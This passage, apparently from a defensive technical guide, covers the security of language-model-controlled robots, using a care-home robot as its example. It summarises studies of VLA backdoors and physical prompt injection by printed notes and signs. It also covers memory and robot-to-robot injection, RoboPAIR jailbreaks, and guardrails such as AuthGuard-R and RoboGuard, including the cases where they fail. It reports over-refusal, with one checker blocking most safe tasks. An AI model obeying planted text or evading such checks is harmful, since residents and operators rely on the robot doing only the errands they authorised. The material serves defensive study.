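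A second language model can check commands without that access. Xie and Wei-Kocsis gave such a model the user's request and the proposed command, and had it block any command that didn't match the request. Attack success fell from 83% to 20%, but the time from request to movement rose from under a second to eight or nine seconds. That delay may be acceptable if the check runs once per errand, but not if it runs before every movement.

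Removing a backdoor is harder than noticing it. Pruning, which deletes suspicious parts of a model, left one INFUSE model unable to complete any of 500 ordinary runs. *TMT* reports a more promising method that trains the model to act the same way with or without the signal that triggers the backdoor. In simulation, this raised the success rate with the signal present from almost zero to between 92.2% and 95.5%, and lowered the ordinary success rate by at most 2.2 percentage points. But the training needs scenes that contain the signal, so the owner has to find the signal first.

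### An update for the care-home robot

Suppose the manufacturer offers an update for all 200 robots. The update contains a new add-on that adapts the language model to care-home errands and a small VLA that replaces the old gripping software. The home can't examine either part itself, so it asks the manufacturer for records and pays a laboratory to do the tests, perhaps sharing the cost with other customers.

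According to the records, the VLA learned from 200 demonstrations, 40 of them from a contractor whom the manufacturer can no longer identify. That is a fifth of the data, twice the share that Guo and colleagues altered in their attack. The home should ask the manufacturer to discard those 40 and retrain from a trusted base model. Training the existing VLA further on good recordings wouldn't guarantee the removal of hidden behaviour, because the backdoor in INFUSE survived that kind of training.

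The laboratory then checks the signatures on both files and runs the same 300 errands through the old and new add-ons. It compares the function calls for each errand, and a person reviews any that involve medicine or a different room. For the gripping software, 30 attempts would probably reveal a drop as large as the one with the strawberries. Telling a 95% success rate from a 90% one would take more than 400 attempts with each version.

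Next, the laboratory adds unusual words to harmless requests, puts ordinary care-home objects such as walking frames, vases and visitors' bags in view, and starts the arm from different positions. The manufacturer can make the starting position harder to use as a signal by having simple control software return the arm to one approved position before the VLA takes over. A technician who can change the approved position could still bypass this safeguard.

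If the manufacturer includes a detector like TrustVLA, it should set the detector up with plenty of clean runs from the home. In a small-scale test by Fu and colleagues, the false-alarm rate was 17.2% with five clean examples and 2.5% with 40.

The home should install the update on one robot first, with the medicine trolley locked. A month without problems wouldn't rule out a backdoor, but any failure during the trial would involve one robot instead of 200. If any check fails, the manufacturer should restore the whole previous version rather than try to repair the new one. It will have to sign that version again under a higher version number, because the robots reject any version numbered lower than the one they are running.

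## Separate commands from what the robot sees and remembers

Even with a clean model and signed rules, the care-home robot may obey someone who never touches it. Suppose the resident in Room 4 asks for her glasses again, and a visitor has left a printed notice on the lounge table directing all deliveries to Room 5. While the robot looks for the glasses, its camera records the notice. The harness then passes the notice's text to the language model along with the resident's request, the standing rules and any notes from memory. Nothing forces the model to treat the request as a command and the notice as just something the robot saw, so the glasses may end up in Room 5.

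The same thing can happen with words on a television screen, a conversation in the corridor, a note in the robot's memory or a message from another robot. The attacker only has to put the words where the robot will read or hear them. A jailbreak differs because it usually comes from a user who is at least entitled to ask the robot for things.

### Correct reading and false signals

In the glasses example, the camera reads the notice correctly. Other attacks falsify the signal itself, for example with a printed pattern that hides a walking frame or a device that feeds false distances to a laser sensor.

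Liu and colleagues point out that the two need different defences. Against a false signal, developers can train the vision software on disturbed images, compare the camera with a distance sensor, or check whether an object has vanished from one image to the next. Against the notice, developers need a rule that text in the surroundings can't change the robot's destination. That rule wouldn't help the robot detect the walking frame, because a robot has to rely on its sensors for information about obstacles.

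### Notes on a robot arm's table

*Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, August 2026) measured how often a paper note could change a robot arm's plan. A VLM, or vision-language model, takes in images as well as text. The experiment used a table with plastic fruit and vegetables and three coloured baskets. The operator wanted a fruit in the blue basket and gave the command in one of three wordings. The attacker could only leave a printed note on the table.

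Each model received an overhead photograph and named an object and a basket. The attack succeeded if the model made the choice the attacker wanted. Each combination of 20 notes, three table layouts and three commands was tested ten times, for 1,800 attack trials per model.

The team then repeated the trials with three defences. The first was an extra instruction to ignore any text in the scene. The second asked the same model, in a fresh call, to check the plan against the operator's command. The third used software to find text in the photograph and paint over it before the model received the image.

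| Model | No defence | Instruction to ignore text | Second check | Text painted over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27.0% | 6.7% | 4.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29.4% | 0.3% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 5.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Notes written to look like orders from an operator or a control system succeeded between 57% and 80% of the time on GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the command, while notes that looked like ordinary labels never worked. Attacks on Gemini succeeded more often when the operator spelled out the whole sorting rule (41.2%) than when the operator gave the simplest command (21.3%), partly because a note could then redefine the rule.

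In 99.9% of the successful attacks, the model's written reasoning mentioned the note. Samarakoon and colleagues therefore split the success rate into two parts:

attack success ≈ P(model mentions the note) × P(model complies, if it mentions the note)

GPT-4o mentioned the note in 35.1% of trials and complied in 76.7% of those, or about 27% of all trials. Gemini mentioned it in 52.1% of trials and complied in 56.4% of those, for a similar total of about 29%. Much of GPT-4o's apparent resistance came from overlooking the note. If it had mentioned every note and complied at the same rate, the attacks would have succeeded about 77% of the time.

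Painting over the text worked every time, but it also stops the robot from reading the name on a pill bottle. The home could leave text visible on objects needed for the errand, but an attacker could then put the note on one of them. The extra instruction is easy to add and worth having, although two of the notes still fooled GPT-4o every time, even with the sorting rule in the command.

These results come from still photographs, and no robot arm carried out the plans. The models tested are also at least a generation older than those of late 2026. The team did not test notes designed to get around the defences, so the zeros in the table may not hold against an attacker who knows which defence the robot uses.

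### Signs for drones and cars

*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025), short for "command hijacking against embodied AI", studied a more determined attacker. This attacker knew the vehicle's task and standing instructions, could test signs on the model beforehand, and could put a readable sign in the vehicle's view, but had no access to the vehicle itself.

The team tested GPT-4o and InternVL, a model with public weights, on simulated drones, photographs of real streets, and a small robotic car in a university corridor. Another vehicle blocked the car's way, so the right decision was to stop. The table shows how often each model made the decision the attacker wanted on images the team had not used to design the signs.

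| Task | What the sign changed | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | Choice of rooftop | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Drone search | Which car it took for a police car | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Driving photographs | The car's next move | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Real car, sign on the obstacle | Stop or drive on | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
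| Real car, sign to the side | Stop or drive on | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

The columns without a sign matter for judging InternVL because it made the attacker's preferred driving decision a third of the time even then. GPT-4o rarely made these mistakes without a sign. In a simulated flight with two rooftops, one clear and one covered in debris, the drone always landed on the clear one when there was no sign. When the team put a sign on the debris-covered roof, the drone chose that roof in 92% of runs. For the landing images used to design the signs, the paper gives a success rate of 72.8% and UC Santa Cruz gives 68.1%.

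In one example, GPT-4o identified the vehicle ahead and the risk of a collision in its reasoning, but still used the sign as grounds for driving on. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mix of Spanish and English also worked, so care-home staff may not be able to read a malicious notice even if they find it.

The team also computed a pattern with no readable words and inserted it digitally into the landing images. It succeeded 10% of the time when it covered 5.5% of the image, and 40% when it covered 64%. They used a different model for this test, so the comparison with signs is rough. They attribute the signs' greater success on new images with GPT-4o to that model's better text recognition, which suggests that attacks with signs could become easier as models get better at reading.

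Burbano and colleagues tested no defences, but they suggest filters, further training and methods with provable guarantees. They doubt that authentication would be enough in public places. A driverless car has to respond to road workers it has never encountered, whereas a household device can accept commands from a fixed list of people. A care home is more like a household because it knows its staff and residents. Firefighters are an exception, but they can press the stop button and push the robot aside.

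### Why a filter for harmful wording fails

A filter for violent or dangerous wording can let malicious text reach the planner. The notes in the robot-arm study were about plastic fruit and coloured baskets, so such a filter would not have blocked them. An instruction to take the glasses to Room 5 sounds equally harmless, and it would be correct if the resident had moved there and asked for it herself.

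The filter would therefore have to accept a sentence from the resident and reject the same sentence on a notice, which it can't do from the wording alone. Blocking everything that looks like an instruction would also block information the robot should take into account, such as a sign that warns of a wet floor and directs people to another corridor.

Liu and colleagues argue that the system should check whether a piece of information is authorized to change what the robot does. They propose that each item carry its source, the identity and authority of whoever supplied it, the time, evidence that nobody has altered it, and a list of what it may influence. In the care home, the wet-floor sign could then make the robot slow down or choose another permitted route, but it would still take the glasses to Room 4.

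Chepuri and Srivastava (2026), in *AuthGuard-R*, apply this idea to each detail of an errand separately. A single trust score for the whole prompt would be too crude, because one prompt can contain a nurse's order, text from a sign and the model's own guesses. They give each detail a list of permitted sources instead:

AllowedSrc(destination) = {operator, supervisor}

A trusted sensor may update the robot's position or report an obstacle, but it can't supply a new destination. The label records only where a value came from, not whether the value is true. Ordinary software has to attach the label, because a model that misreads a notice as an order might label it as one.

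### AuthGuard-R and the safe route to the wrong room

A robot can carry the glasses to Room 5 without hitting anyone or breaking a speed limit. A guardrail that checks only for physical danger would approve every step. Chepuri and Srivastava call this "safety-compliant mission hijacking", and they define it as

H = X × S × (1 − A)

X is 1 if the robot can carry out the plan, S is 1 if every action passes the safety check, and A is 1 if every action falls within the mission that the operator approved. Each is 0 otherwise. For the delivery to Room 5, H = 1 × 1 × (1 − 0) = 1, so the delivery counts as a hijacking. The definition also covers a robot that safely picks up the wrong package or turns on a camera it doesn't need.

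AuthGuard-R, which they proposed in September 2026, treats the language model as a source of suggestions with no authority of its own. It puts two gates between the model and the motors:

1. Software turns the operator's request into a structured mission. The mission lists the robot, the permitted actions, objects and places, any limits, and an expiry time. If a detail is missing or ambiguous, the software asks the operator.
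2. The operator checks the mission and signs it with a secret key.
3. The language model proposes an action. Other software converts it to a standard format and labels the source of each value.
4. The authorisation gate checks the signature and expiry time, whether the mission is still active, and whether this is the right robot. It then compares the action, object, place and limits with the mission. One mismatch is enough for a rejection, and risky actions need extra approvals.
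5. The safety gate checks whether the action is physically safe at that moment.
6. The robot acts only if both gates accept.

In the glasses example, the signature is valid and the robot is the right one, but Room 5 isn't in the mission, so the authorisation gate rejects the trip. The robot can then ask for help. If the resident really has moved, someone signs a new version of the mission that includes Room 5, and the gate allows the trip.

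Chepuri and Srivastava first tested the gates with 11 unauthorised actions that were physically safe and seven legitimate ones. The safety gate alone let all 11 through. With both gates, the system blocked all 11 and accepted all seven legitimate actions.

They then gave two language models false instructions through untrusted channels such as camera text and speech transcripts. Claude Haiku 4.5 proposed an unauthorised action in 23 of 120 trials, and Qwen2.5 7B did so in 86 of 120. The authorisation gate rejected all 109 proposals. The home could therefore switch to a model that follows false instructions more often without weakening this check, although the robot would waste more time on rejected plans.

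The gate compares two structured records, and Chepuri and Srivastava prove that it can't accept an action outside the mission as long as nobody can forge a signature and the comparison is programmed correctly. The 109 rejections are therefore mainly evidence that their program does what the proof assumes. The tests included only seven legitimate actions, too few to estimate how often the gate would wrongly block one, and involved no robot or simulator.

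In one early failure, a mission was supposed to let the robot return to base only when its battery was low, but the written mission left out that condition, so the gate accepted an unjustified return. After the condition was added, the gate rejected the same action. If an operator signed an overly broad mission or confirmed the wrong room, the gate would enforce that mistake too.

A false map also defeats this check. If the map places the robot in Room 4 when it is in Room 5, the authorisation gate will approve the delivery. A VLA poses a further problem because raw arm movements don't specify an object or a destination. The gate can check the instruction that a planner sends to the VLA, but it can't check whether the VLA follows it.

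### Memories that turn into instructions

If the robot saves a notice's content as a note about deliveries, the effect can last long after someone throws the notice away. A false note that the robot retrieves for three errands a day would affect 90 errands in a month, or 21 if unconfirmed notes expired after a week.

Automatic summaries can make the problem worse. Suppose a visitor tells the robot that the resident in Room 4 takes two white pills, and the robot's nightly summary stores the claim without its source. A week later, the claim looks like any other fact about the resident. A summary should keep the source of each claim and have no more authority than its least trusted source.

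Liu and colleagues also call for future research on safeguards that would quarantine new notes, check a note's source when the robot saves it and again when it retrieves it, and undo bad entries. Their survey includes only two attacks on context and memory. One altered the worked examples that a model receives with its instructions, and the other introduced untrusted content through several kinds of input. Neither description involves a false memory that resurfaces weeks later, so a supplier that advertises secure memory should be able to produce its own tests.

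### Messages between robots

A robot that rejects a stranger's claim may accept the same claim from a teammate. Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026), in *When Prompts Control Robots*, tested this in a simulated kitchen, where one GPT-4o-mini call chose the next action for every robot in a team. They added false instructions to the text describing one robot's observations, as if its camera had read a sign. This also affected teammates whose own observations were unchanged. Giving each robot its own model call made the attack less successful but did not fully prevent it.

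Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Coordination Becomes a Threat*, compared three ways of organising a team of robots: the robots talked directly to each other, talked after a central planner had proposed a plan, or sent reports to a central planner that revised the plan. The attacker either could speak to one robot from outside the team or controlled one robot in it. Unsafe claims led to unsafe actions under all three arrangements, so putting a central planner in charge doesn't solve the problem.

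One defence records where each claim came from and checks the evidence for it before another robot can use it. This reduced the violation rate from 70.0% to 36.6%, which is a useful improvement, but the remaining rate is far too high for a robot that carries medicine.

There is even less research than Liu and colleagues' four attack records and four defence records suggest. Two of the attack records are earlier and later versions of one project by Huang's team. Two of the defence records come from the same papers as the attacks described here, and the other two were not designed for language models.

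Until better defences exist, the care home can limit what a message can do. When another robot reports a crowded corridor, the robot may add a hazard to the map, since a false report would usually cause only a detour. When another robot reports that the corridor is clear, the robot shouldn't remove a hazard until it has checked with its own sensors.

### Permissions for the care-home robot

The home can combine these rules in one table, which the separate module enforces outside the language model. Staff sign errands with a badge, and residents confirm simple ones with a wristband. Visitors can make requests, but a resident or staff member has to confirm them. Anyone may ask the robot to pause, although false warnings could then keep it stopped.

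| Source | How the robot identifies it | What it may influence | What it may not change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse or manager | Badge and signed errand | The object, destination and recipient | Standing rules, which need the separate approval procedure |
| Resident | Wristband | Simple errands for herself | Medicine deliveries or other residents' errands |
| Unidentified speech | No reliable identification | A pause, or a request awaiting confirmation | A confirmed errand |
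| Signs, screens and labels | Text read by the camera | Caution, choice of permitted route, and matching an object to the signed errand | The object, destination or recipient |
| Cameras and distance sensors | Built-in sensors, checked against each other | Positions of people and obstacles | The errand, or who counts as a nurse |
| Memory | Source and date saved with each note | Where to look first, and harmless preferences | Medicine, recipients or permissions |
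| Other robots | Signed message with the sender's identity | New hazards on the map | Existing hazards, until the robot's own sensors confirm the change |
| Language model | Output labelled as the model's own | Proposed steps within the errand | Any permission in this table |

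## Check plans before the robot acts

A properly signed mission can still lead to a dangerous plan. Suppose a nurse asks the care-home robot to fetch a tray from the kitchen while the cook is carrying hot pans across the floor. AuthGuard-R's authorisation gate would approve the mission because the nurse signed it. The robot needs another component to check whether the plan is safe in that building at that moment.

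That component should be separate from the planner, so that the planner proposes actions and the checker approves or rejects them. Liu and colleagues describe this as a form of privilege separation, a security principle that divides a system so that no single part has every permission. The checker can stop a dangerous plan whether an attack or a mistake produced it.

### How RoboGuard works

Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, introduced a checker called RoboGuard. It works in five steps:

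1. Before the robot starts work, a designer writes short safety rules in English and describes the robot's skills. The main experiments used three rules: respect privacy, don't physically harm anyone, and avoid potentially hazardous areas.
2. As the robot works, its software keeps a map of the regions it can drive to. The map links each object or person to a nearby region.
3. A language model applies the rules to the current map and writes constraints, with a reason for each. It receives the rules, the skills and the map, but never the user's words, so a jailbreak aimed at the planner doesn't reach it. Ravichandran and colleagues call it the "root-of-trust" model.
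4. Ordinary software translates the planner's proposal into the vocabulary of the constraints, such as goto(kitchen).
5. An automaton, a simple machine with a fixed set of states, reads the plan one step at a time. If it ends in an accepting state, the plan goes ahead. Otherwise RoboGuard blocks the plan and enforces the constraints.

The constraints are written in linear temporal logic, a notation for what must always, never or eventually happen. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey from August 2026, calls temporal logic the dominant language for specifying the behaviour of such agents.

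| Notation | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| !p | p is not the case | !goto(kitchen) |
| G(p) | p holds at every step | G(!goto(kitchen)): never go to the kitchen |
| F(p) | p holds now or at some later step | F(goto(dock)): go to the charging dock eventually |
| p → q | If p holds, q must hold | pick_up(teapot) → G(!goto(kitchen)) |
| p U q | p holds until q does | !goto(kitchen) U hand_over(teapot) |

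RoboGuard joins the constraints into a single formula, which a plan must satisfy in full:

φ_safe = φ⁽¹⁾ ∧ φ⁽²⁾ ∧ … ∧ φ⁽ⁿ⁾

Here φ⁽¹⁾ holds the constraints for the first rule, φ⁽²⁾ those for the second, and so on, and ∧ means "and".

### A person in the kitchen

Suppose the care-home robot's map shows the cook in the kitchen. The root-of-trust model derives G(!goto(kitchen)) from the rule against harming anyone, because the robot might collide with the cook. The planner proposes two steps, goto(kitchen) and pick_up(tray).

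The automaton for this constraint has two states, "satisfied" and "violated". It starts in "satisfied", and once it enters "violated" it can't leave.

| Step | State before | State after |
|---|---|---|
| goto(kitchen) | Satisfied | Violated |
| pick_up(tray) | Violated | Violated |

The plan ends in "violated", so RoboGuard rejects it before the robot moves. A plan to go to the lounge and pick up the glasses would stay in "satisfied" throughout and pass.

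This constraint is much too strict for a care home, where the robot's job is to visit people. But it is realistic. In the examples that Ravichandran and colleagues publish, the model forbade the robot to enter regions where there was a person. The designer could write a narrower rule, such as not carrying hot drinks towards people, which might become

G(pick_up(teapot) → G(!goto(kitchen)))

The robot may now go to the kitchen and pick up a teapot there, but it may not pick up a teapot elsewhere and then go to the kitchen. The two plans contain the same steps in a different order, so the notation has to represent time. The formula still wrongly keeps the robot out of the kitchen after it has handed the teapot over. Using "until" would fix that.

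If the cook isn't on the map, RoboGuard has nothing to base the constraint on, and the original plan passes. Ravichandran and colleagues show this with a real wheeled robot that an attacker had told to find a person and drive into them. The map contained nobody at first, so RoboGuard let the robot explore. Once the robot had found someone and added them to the map, RoboGuard wrote a constraint that stopped the robot from approaching them.

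The care-home robot might likewise detect the cook from the corridor and abandon the trip. But writing new constraints takes time. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, found that RoboGuard took an average of 7.59 seconds to check each household task. The robot should therefore stop whenever a person appears on the map and wait for the new constraints. RoboGuard can't help if the robot's cameras never detect the cook.

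### What the theorem guarantees

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that RoboGuard's second stage always enforces the safety constraints φ_safe, whatever plan the language model proposes. Even an attacker who fully controls the planner therefore cannot get a plan that breaks one of them past the automaton.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the constraints are right. One published example concerns a doorway that the robot shouldn't block. The model's reason was that the robot must leave immediately after going there, and its constraint was

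G(goto(doorway) → F(!goto(doorway)))

The formula requires only that the plan include a later step other than "go to the doorway". If the doorway is the care home's fire exit, the plan "go to the fire exit, pick up the umbrella" satisfies the formula and the theorem holds, even though the robot is still blocking the exit.

Newer language models may not solve this problem. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) cites a case study in which GPT-5 usually wrote formal models with correct syntax, but whether they had the right meaning remained unresolved. A program can check syntax, but checking meaning requires someone who knows what the designer intended.

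The map also has to be accurate, as Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge. If an attacker deletes the cook from it, RoboGuard will enforce the constraints for an empty kitchen. The plan's steps must also describe everything the robot will do, and often they don't.

*GARV* (Das, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) shows that a step such as "go to the laboratory" can hide an unsafe route. The researchers connected RoboGuard to SPINE, the planner from the original experiments, and ran 14 cases offline. RoboGuard always wrote the correct constraint, which was that the robot must never enter a construction area. In two cases it still approved a plan whose route led through that area, because the plan named only the destination. The same could happen in the care home if "go to Room 4" took the robot through a crowded dining room.

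They fix this by expanding each step into the regions along its route before running the automaton. In 28 further cases, this exposed all 12 hidden hazards and gave the right verdict on the other 16. The executor then has to follow the route the checker approved, because another equally short route may be unsafe.

Five of the 14 cases produced no verdict because SPINE and RoboGuard used different formats for an "inspect" command. The care home should have its robot treat a check without a verdict as a rejection, or an attacker could get a plan through by crashing the checker.

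### How well RoboGuard worked

Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard with a GPT-4o planner on seven harmful behaviours:

- finding the most harmful place to detonate a bomb
- blocking an emergency exit
- finding a weapon
- knocking a shelf onto someone
- entering a dangerous area
- spying on someone
- driving into someone

Each behaviour was worded in ten ways, and every wording was tested in three kinds of simulated surroundings, for 210 evaluations per attack. RoboPAIR was the strongest attack.

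| Attack | Harmful plans executed without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Request inside a fixed template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR, prepared against the unguarded planner | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR, with access to RoboGuard's decisions | Not applicable | 2.5% |
| The same, plus the map | Not applicable | 2.9% |
| The same as the 2.5% attack, plus the constraints | Not applicable | 3.8% |
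| RoboPAIR, with access to all of these | Not applicable | 5.2% |

Testing a planner only with plain harmful requests can wrongly suggest that it doesn't need a guardrail. In the first row, the planner refused 98.75% of these requests without one, but the RoboPAIR attack succeeded more than 90% of the time.

Giving the attacker full access to RoboGuard's internal information raised the attack success rate from 2.3% to 5.2%. That is a good result for the design, since little of the protection evidently depends on secrecy. But about 11 of 210 attempts by a well-informed attacker would still succeed, and a persistent visitor to a care home can try many times.

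RoboGuard also stopped all 35 RoboPAIR attacks on a real Jackal robot, all of which had succeeded without it. However, 35 attempts are too few to rule out occasional failures. Ravichandran and colleagues attribute the better result than in simulation to the real scenes being easier than the hardest simulated ones.

RoboGuard blocked none of the ten harmless tasks. The indoor ones included inspecting a plant, counting chairs and finding a lost computer, and none required the robot to approach anyone. The result is therefore little evidence of how often RoboGuard would block a delivery to a resident.

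#### The effect of step-by-step reasoning

The root-of-trust model normally writes out its reasoning about each rule before it produces constraints. Ravichandran and colleagues removed this step and repeated the RoboPAIR attack in the simulated office building. They also varied temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is.

| Root-of-trust model | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.5 |
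|---|---|---|
| With step-by-step reasoning | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| Without it | 12.8% | 25.7% |

Without the reasoning, the attack succeeded three times as often at temperature 0 and six times as often at 0.5. The model missed constraints and wrote incorrect ones. Even with reasoning, it had trouble with constraints that involved time and with objects whose danger depends on their use, such as a hammer.

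Each check used one language-model query and about 4,330 tokens. The attackers that adapted to RoboGuard used 15 queries and between 20,000 and 53,000 tokens, which Ravichandran and colleagues present as an extra burden on attackers. That comparison overstates the defence's advantage, because an attacker may need to find a successful request only once, while the robot has to keep running checks throughout its working life.

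### Later tests and wrong constraints

Other researchers have since obtained less impressive results with RoboGuard. In *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots*, Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2026) tested it against 70 attacks, and four succeeded. When the attacker could read RoboGuard's rules, constraints and verdicts, seven succeeded.

Every harmful plan that got through did so because of a wrong constraint, as we would expect from the theorem. In one case, a request included leaving an oven on with its door open, and RoboGuard's model wrote a constraint that forbade the robot to turn the oven *off*. In another, the attacker wanted the robot to move a carbon monoxide detector away from its outlet. The model's constraints forbade switching the detector off but not moving it. They also required it to end up on a closet shelf, where the attacker wanted it, and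 the automaton enforced this as a safety rule.

Taheri and colleagues also tried 97 longer instructions, most of which mixed harmless tasks with a harmful one. RoboGuard allowed harmful actions in 9.3% of them and handled only 16.5% correctly, partly because it accepts or rejects a plan as a whole. If a visitor asks the care-home robot to fetch a resident's glasses and leave a chair in front of the fire exit, rejecting the whole plan leaves the resident without her glasses.

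A system called RuleGraph divides a request into parts, discards the harmful ones and plans for the rest. It makes a plan for each relevant safety rule, then merges the plans and checks the result against all the rules together. The planner has to explain how each plan avoids harm, but the judge never sees the explanation, so a persuasive argument can't make up for a bad plan. RuleGraph let no attacks through, handled 83.5% of the mixed instructions correctly and completed all 40 purely harmless ones. Independent researchers should repeat the comparison, since RuleGraph's developers ran it themselves. The repeated planning and judging is also likely to be slow.

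Wang and colleagues tested RoboGuard in a simulated home with 300 unsafe instructions, covering dangers such as fire, electric shock and poisoning. With a GPT-4o planner, RoboGuard reduced the share of attacks that caused harm from 47.7% without a guardrail to 23.9%. The reduction was far larger in the original experiments, in which most of the harm came from where a wheeled robot drove or what it inspected.

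They also report that RoboGuard never intervened in 82% of the attacks. That is hard to reconcile with the fall in harm, because stopping all of the other 18% would lower the harm rate by at most 18 percentage points, and it fell by almost 24. Wang and colleagues credit RoboGuard's ability to make the planner try again. Perhaps they didn't count it as an intervention when RoboGuard rejected the first plan and accepted a second. The harm rate is the more useful figure for a buyer because it records what happened in the simulated home.

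### PROTEA, a language model as judge

RoboGuard uses a language model to write constraints and an automaton to check plans against them. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) has a language model judge the plan directly, so nobody has to write formal rules. This check doesn't require knowing whether the planner has a backdoor such as MuTRAP, which some of PROTEA's developers also built.

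A judge has to notice harm that builds up over many steps. For example, a robot might pour bleach into a cup, do several harmless chores, and later use the cup to serve coffee. Each action may look acceptable on its own. PROTEA therefore does the following:

1. It removes objects that the plan doesn't involve from the description of the surroundings.
2. It gives the judge one action at a time, together with the remaining objects and the actions so far.
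3. If the judge finds the action harmless, another language-model call predicts how the action changes the surroundings, and PROTEA stores the result. The cup now contains bleach.
4. It repeats this for the next action, and stops the robot if the judge finds one malicious.

Removing objects from the description simplifies the judge's task, but it could also hide the danger. The plan "go to the kitchen, pick up the tray" doesn't mention the cook, so a strict filter might leave the cook out. Filters for care-home robots should always keep people in the description.

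To test PROTEA, Altaweel and colleagues built HarmPlan, a set of harmless and harmful household plans. They started with 750 ordinary plans and inserted harmful behaviours from a list of 91, such as putting a metal fork in a microwave and switching it on. In the hardest plans, at least five harmless steps separated the harmful ones.

They measured precision (the share of flagged plans that were harmful) and recall (the share of harmful plans that the judge flagged). The table compares PROTEA with a simpler method that gives the judge the whole plan at once.

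| Judge | Whole plan: precision | Whole plan: recall | PROTEA: precision | PROTEA: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.2% | 94.0% | 80.7% | 92.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96.3% | 85.5% | 75.4% | 85.6% |
| Grok-3-mini | 92.9% | 95.5% | 68.9% | 94.6% |

For these three models, the more elaborate method was worse. With Grok-3-mini, the number of harmless plans flagged for every 100 harmful ones caught rose from about 8 to 45. When the models checked actions one at a time, they flagged a robot for approaching a bin or turning on a second light, before anything harmful had happened.

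PROTEA was more useful with weaker judges. When given whole plans, Llama 3.3 70B caught 78.7% of the harmful ones, Mixtral 8x22B caught 53.2% and Phi-4 caught 50.7%. Removing irrelevant objects improved their recall by up to about 30% on the harder plans, and PROTEA's step-by-step method gave the best results overall. Developers should test both methods with the model they intend to use.

These figures would look worse in a care home, where nearly every plan is harmless. If one plan in 1,000 were harmful, a judge that caught all of them and wrongly flagged 2% of the rest would raise about 20 false alarms for each real one. Staff who had got used to dismissing false alarms might well dismiss a real one too.

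### Formal rules and learned judgement

Wang and colleagues compared six guardrails under the same attacks. The table gives their results with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the planner. They measured the checking times with GPT-4o as the planner.

| Guardrail | How it decides | Attacks that caused harm | Safe tasks blocked | Checking time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 41.9% | | |
| AgentSpec | Fixed rules for each action | 31.6% | 3.7% | 0.00 s |
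| RoboGuard | Constraints written by a model, then an automaton | 23.7% | 3.3% | 7.59 s |
| MADRA | Debate between several model agents | 24.6% | 5.7% | 9.72 s |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, text only | A trained model checks the request | 17.7% | 2.7% | Under 1 s |
| EMBGuard, text only | A trained model checks the request | 17.5% | 18.1% | Under 1 s |
| RoboSafe | Safety conditions written by a model, checked before each action | 15.1% | 74.9% | 22.81 s |

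**Coverage.** Fixed rules are fast and rarely block legitimate tasks, but they miss dangers that nobody anticipated, which probably explains AgentSpec's high harm rate. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise called SafeGate. A language model looks for hazards in the task, the surroundings and the information the robot has about the person. Conventional code then authorises the task, rejects it or requests more information. For instance, if someone asks the robot to take hot coffee to their daughter, SafeGate may need to request her age. If SafeGate has no safety template for a hazard the model finds, the task has to wait until a person adds one.

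**Shared weaknesses.** A second model adds less protection if it makes the same mistakes as the first. The chance that both fail is

P(both fail) = P(planner fails) × P(checker fails, if the planner fails)

Suppose an attack fools the planner 60% of the time and the checker misses 5% of harmful plans. If their mistakes are unrelated, the attack gets past both 3% of the time. If the checker misses half of the plans that come from a fooled planner, the attack gets past both 30% of the time. In the original RoboGuard experiments, GPT-4o was both the planner and the root-of-trust model, so a backdoor in GPT-4o could have affected both. Liu and colleagues add that two models can fail together if they rely on the same false map.

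Prompt injection can still reach the root-of-trust model through the map, even if the model never sees the user's words. If the robot stored the text of a notice as an object's name, the model would read that text when writing the constraints. The map should therefore use only object names from a fixed list.

**False refusals.** RoboSafe prevented the most harm but blocked three-quarters of safe tasks (91% with GPT-4o as the planner), so a care home would soon switch it off. Giving trained models the camera image as well as the text reduced false refusals but let more harm through. When Llama Guard checked the request, adding the image raised the harm rate from 17.7% to 24.6%. Wang and colleagues suggest that a picture full of ordinary household objects makes a dangerous request seem safe.

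Llama Guard had the best overall score in both comparisons, even though the version in the table checks only the request. But it missed 67% of requests that an attacker had reworded to sound harmless. It also can't detect a harmful plan that a backdoor produces from an innocent request, so it would complement a plan checker rather than replace one.

**Delay.** Most of the delay comes from the language model that writes the constraints, and the logic is rarely the slow part. Das and colleagues found that RoboGuard's automaton took about half a millisecond to check a short plan, though *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) warns that temporal-logic reasoning can be very demanding in the worst case. A robot can reuse the constraints for several plans as long as the map and the rules stay the same.

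Other systems try to make the constraints more reliable. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes SELP, which has a model translate an instruction several times and uses the most common translation. This should help with occasional slips, but not with a mistake the model makes every time. SELP also assumes that the user's instruction is safe, as Obi and colleagues point out, so it could carry out a harmful one. Another system learns new constraints from past failures and removes those that trigger too often. In a care home, that might let a visitor get the medicine rule removed by repeatedly asking for pills.

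### A checker for the care-home robot

The home should have an engineer write the most important constraints by hand. For the medicine rule, a constraint could forbid the robot to hand over any object from the trolley until a nurse's badge is present:

!hand_over(medicine) U nurse_badge

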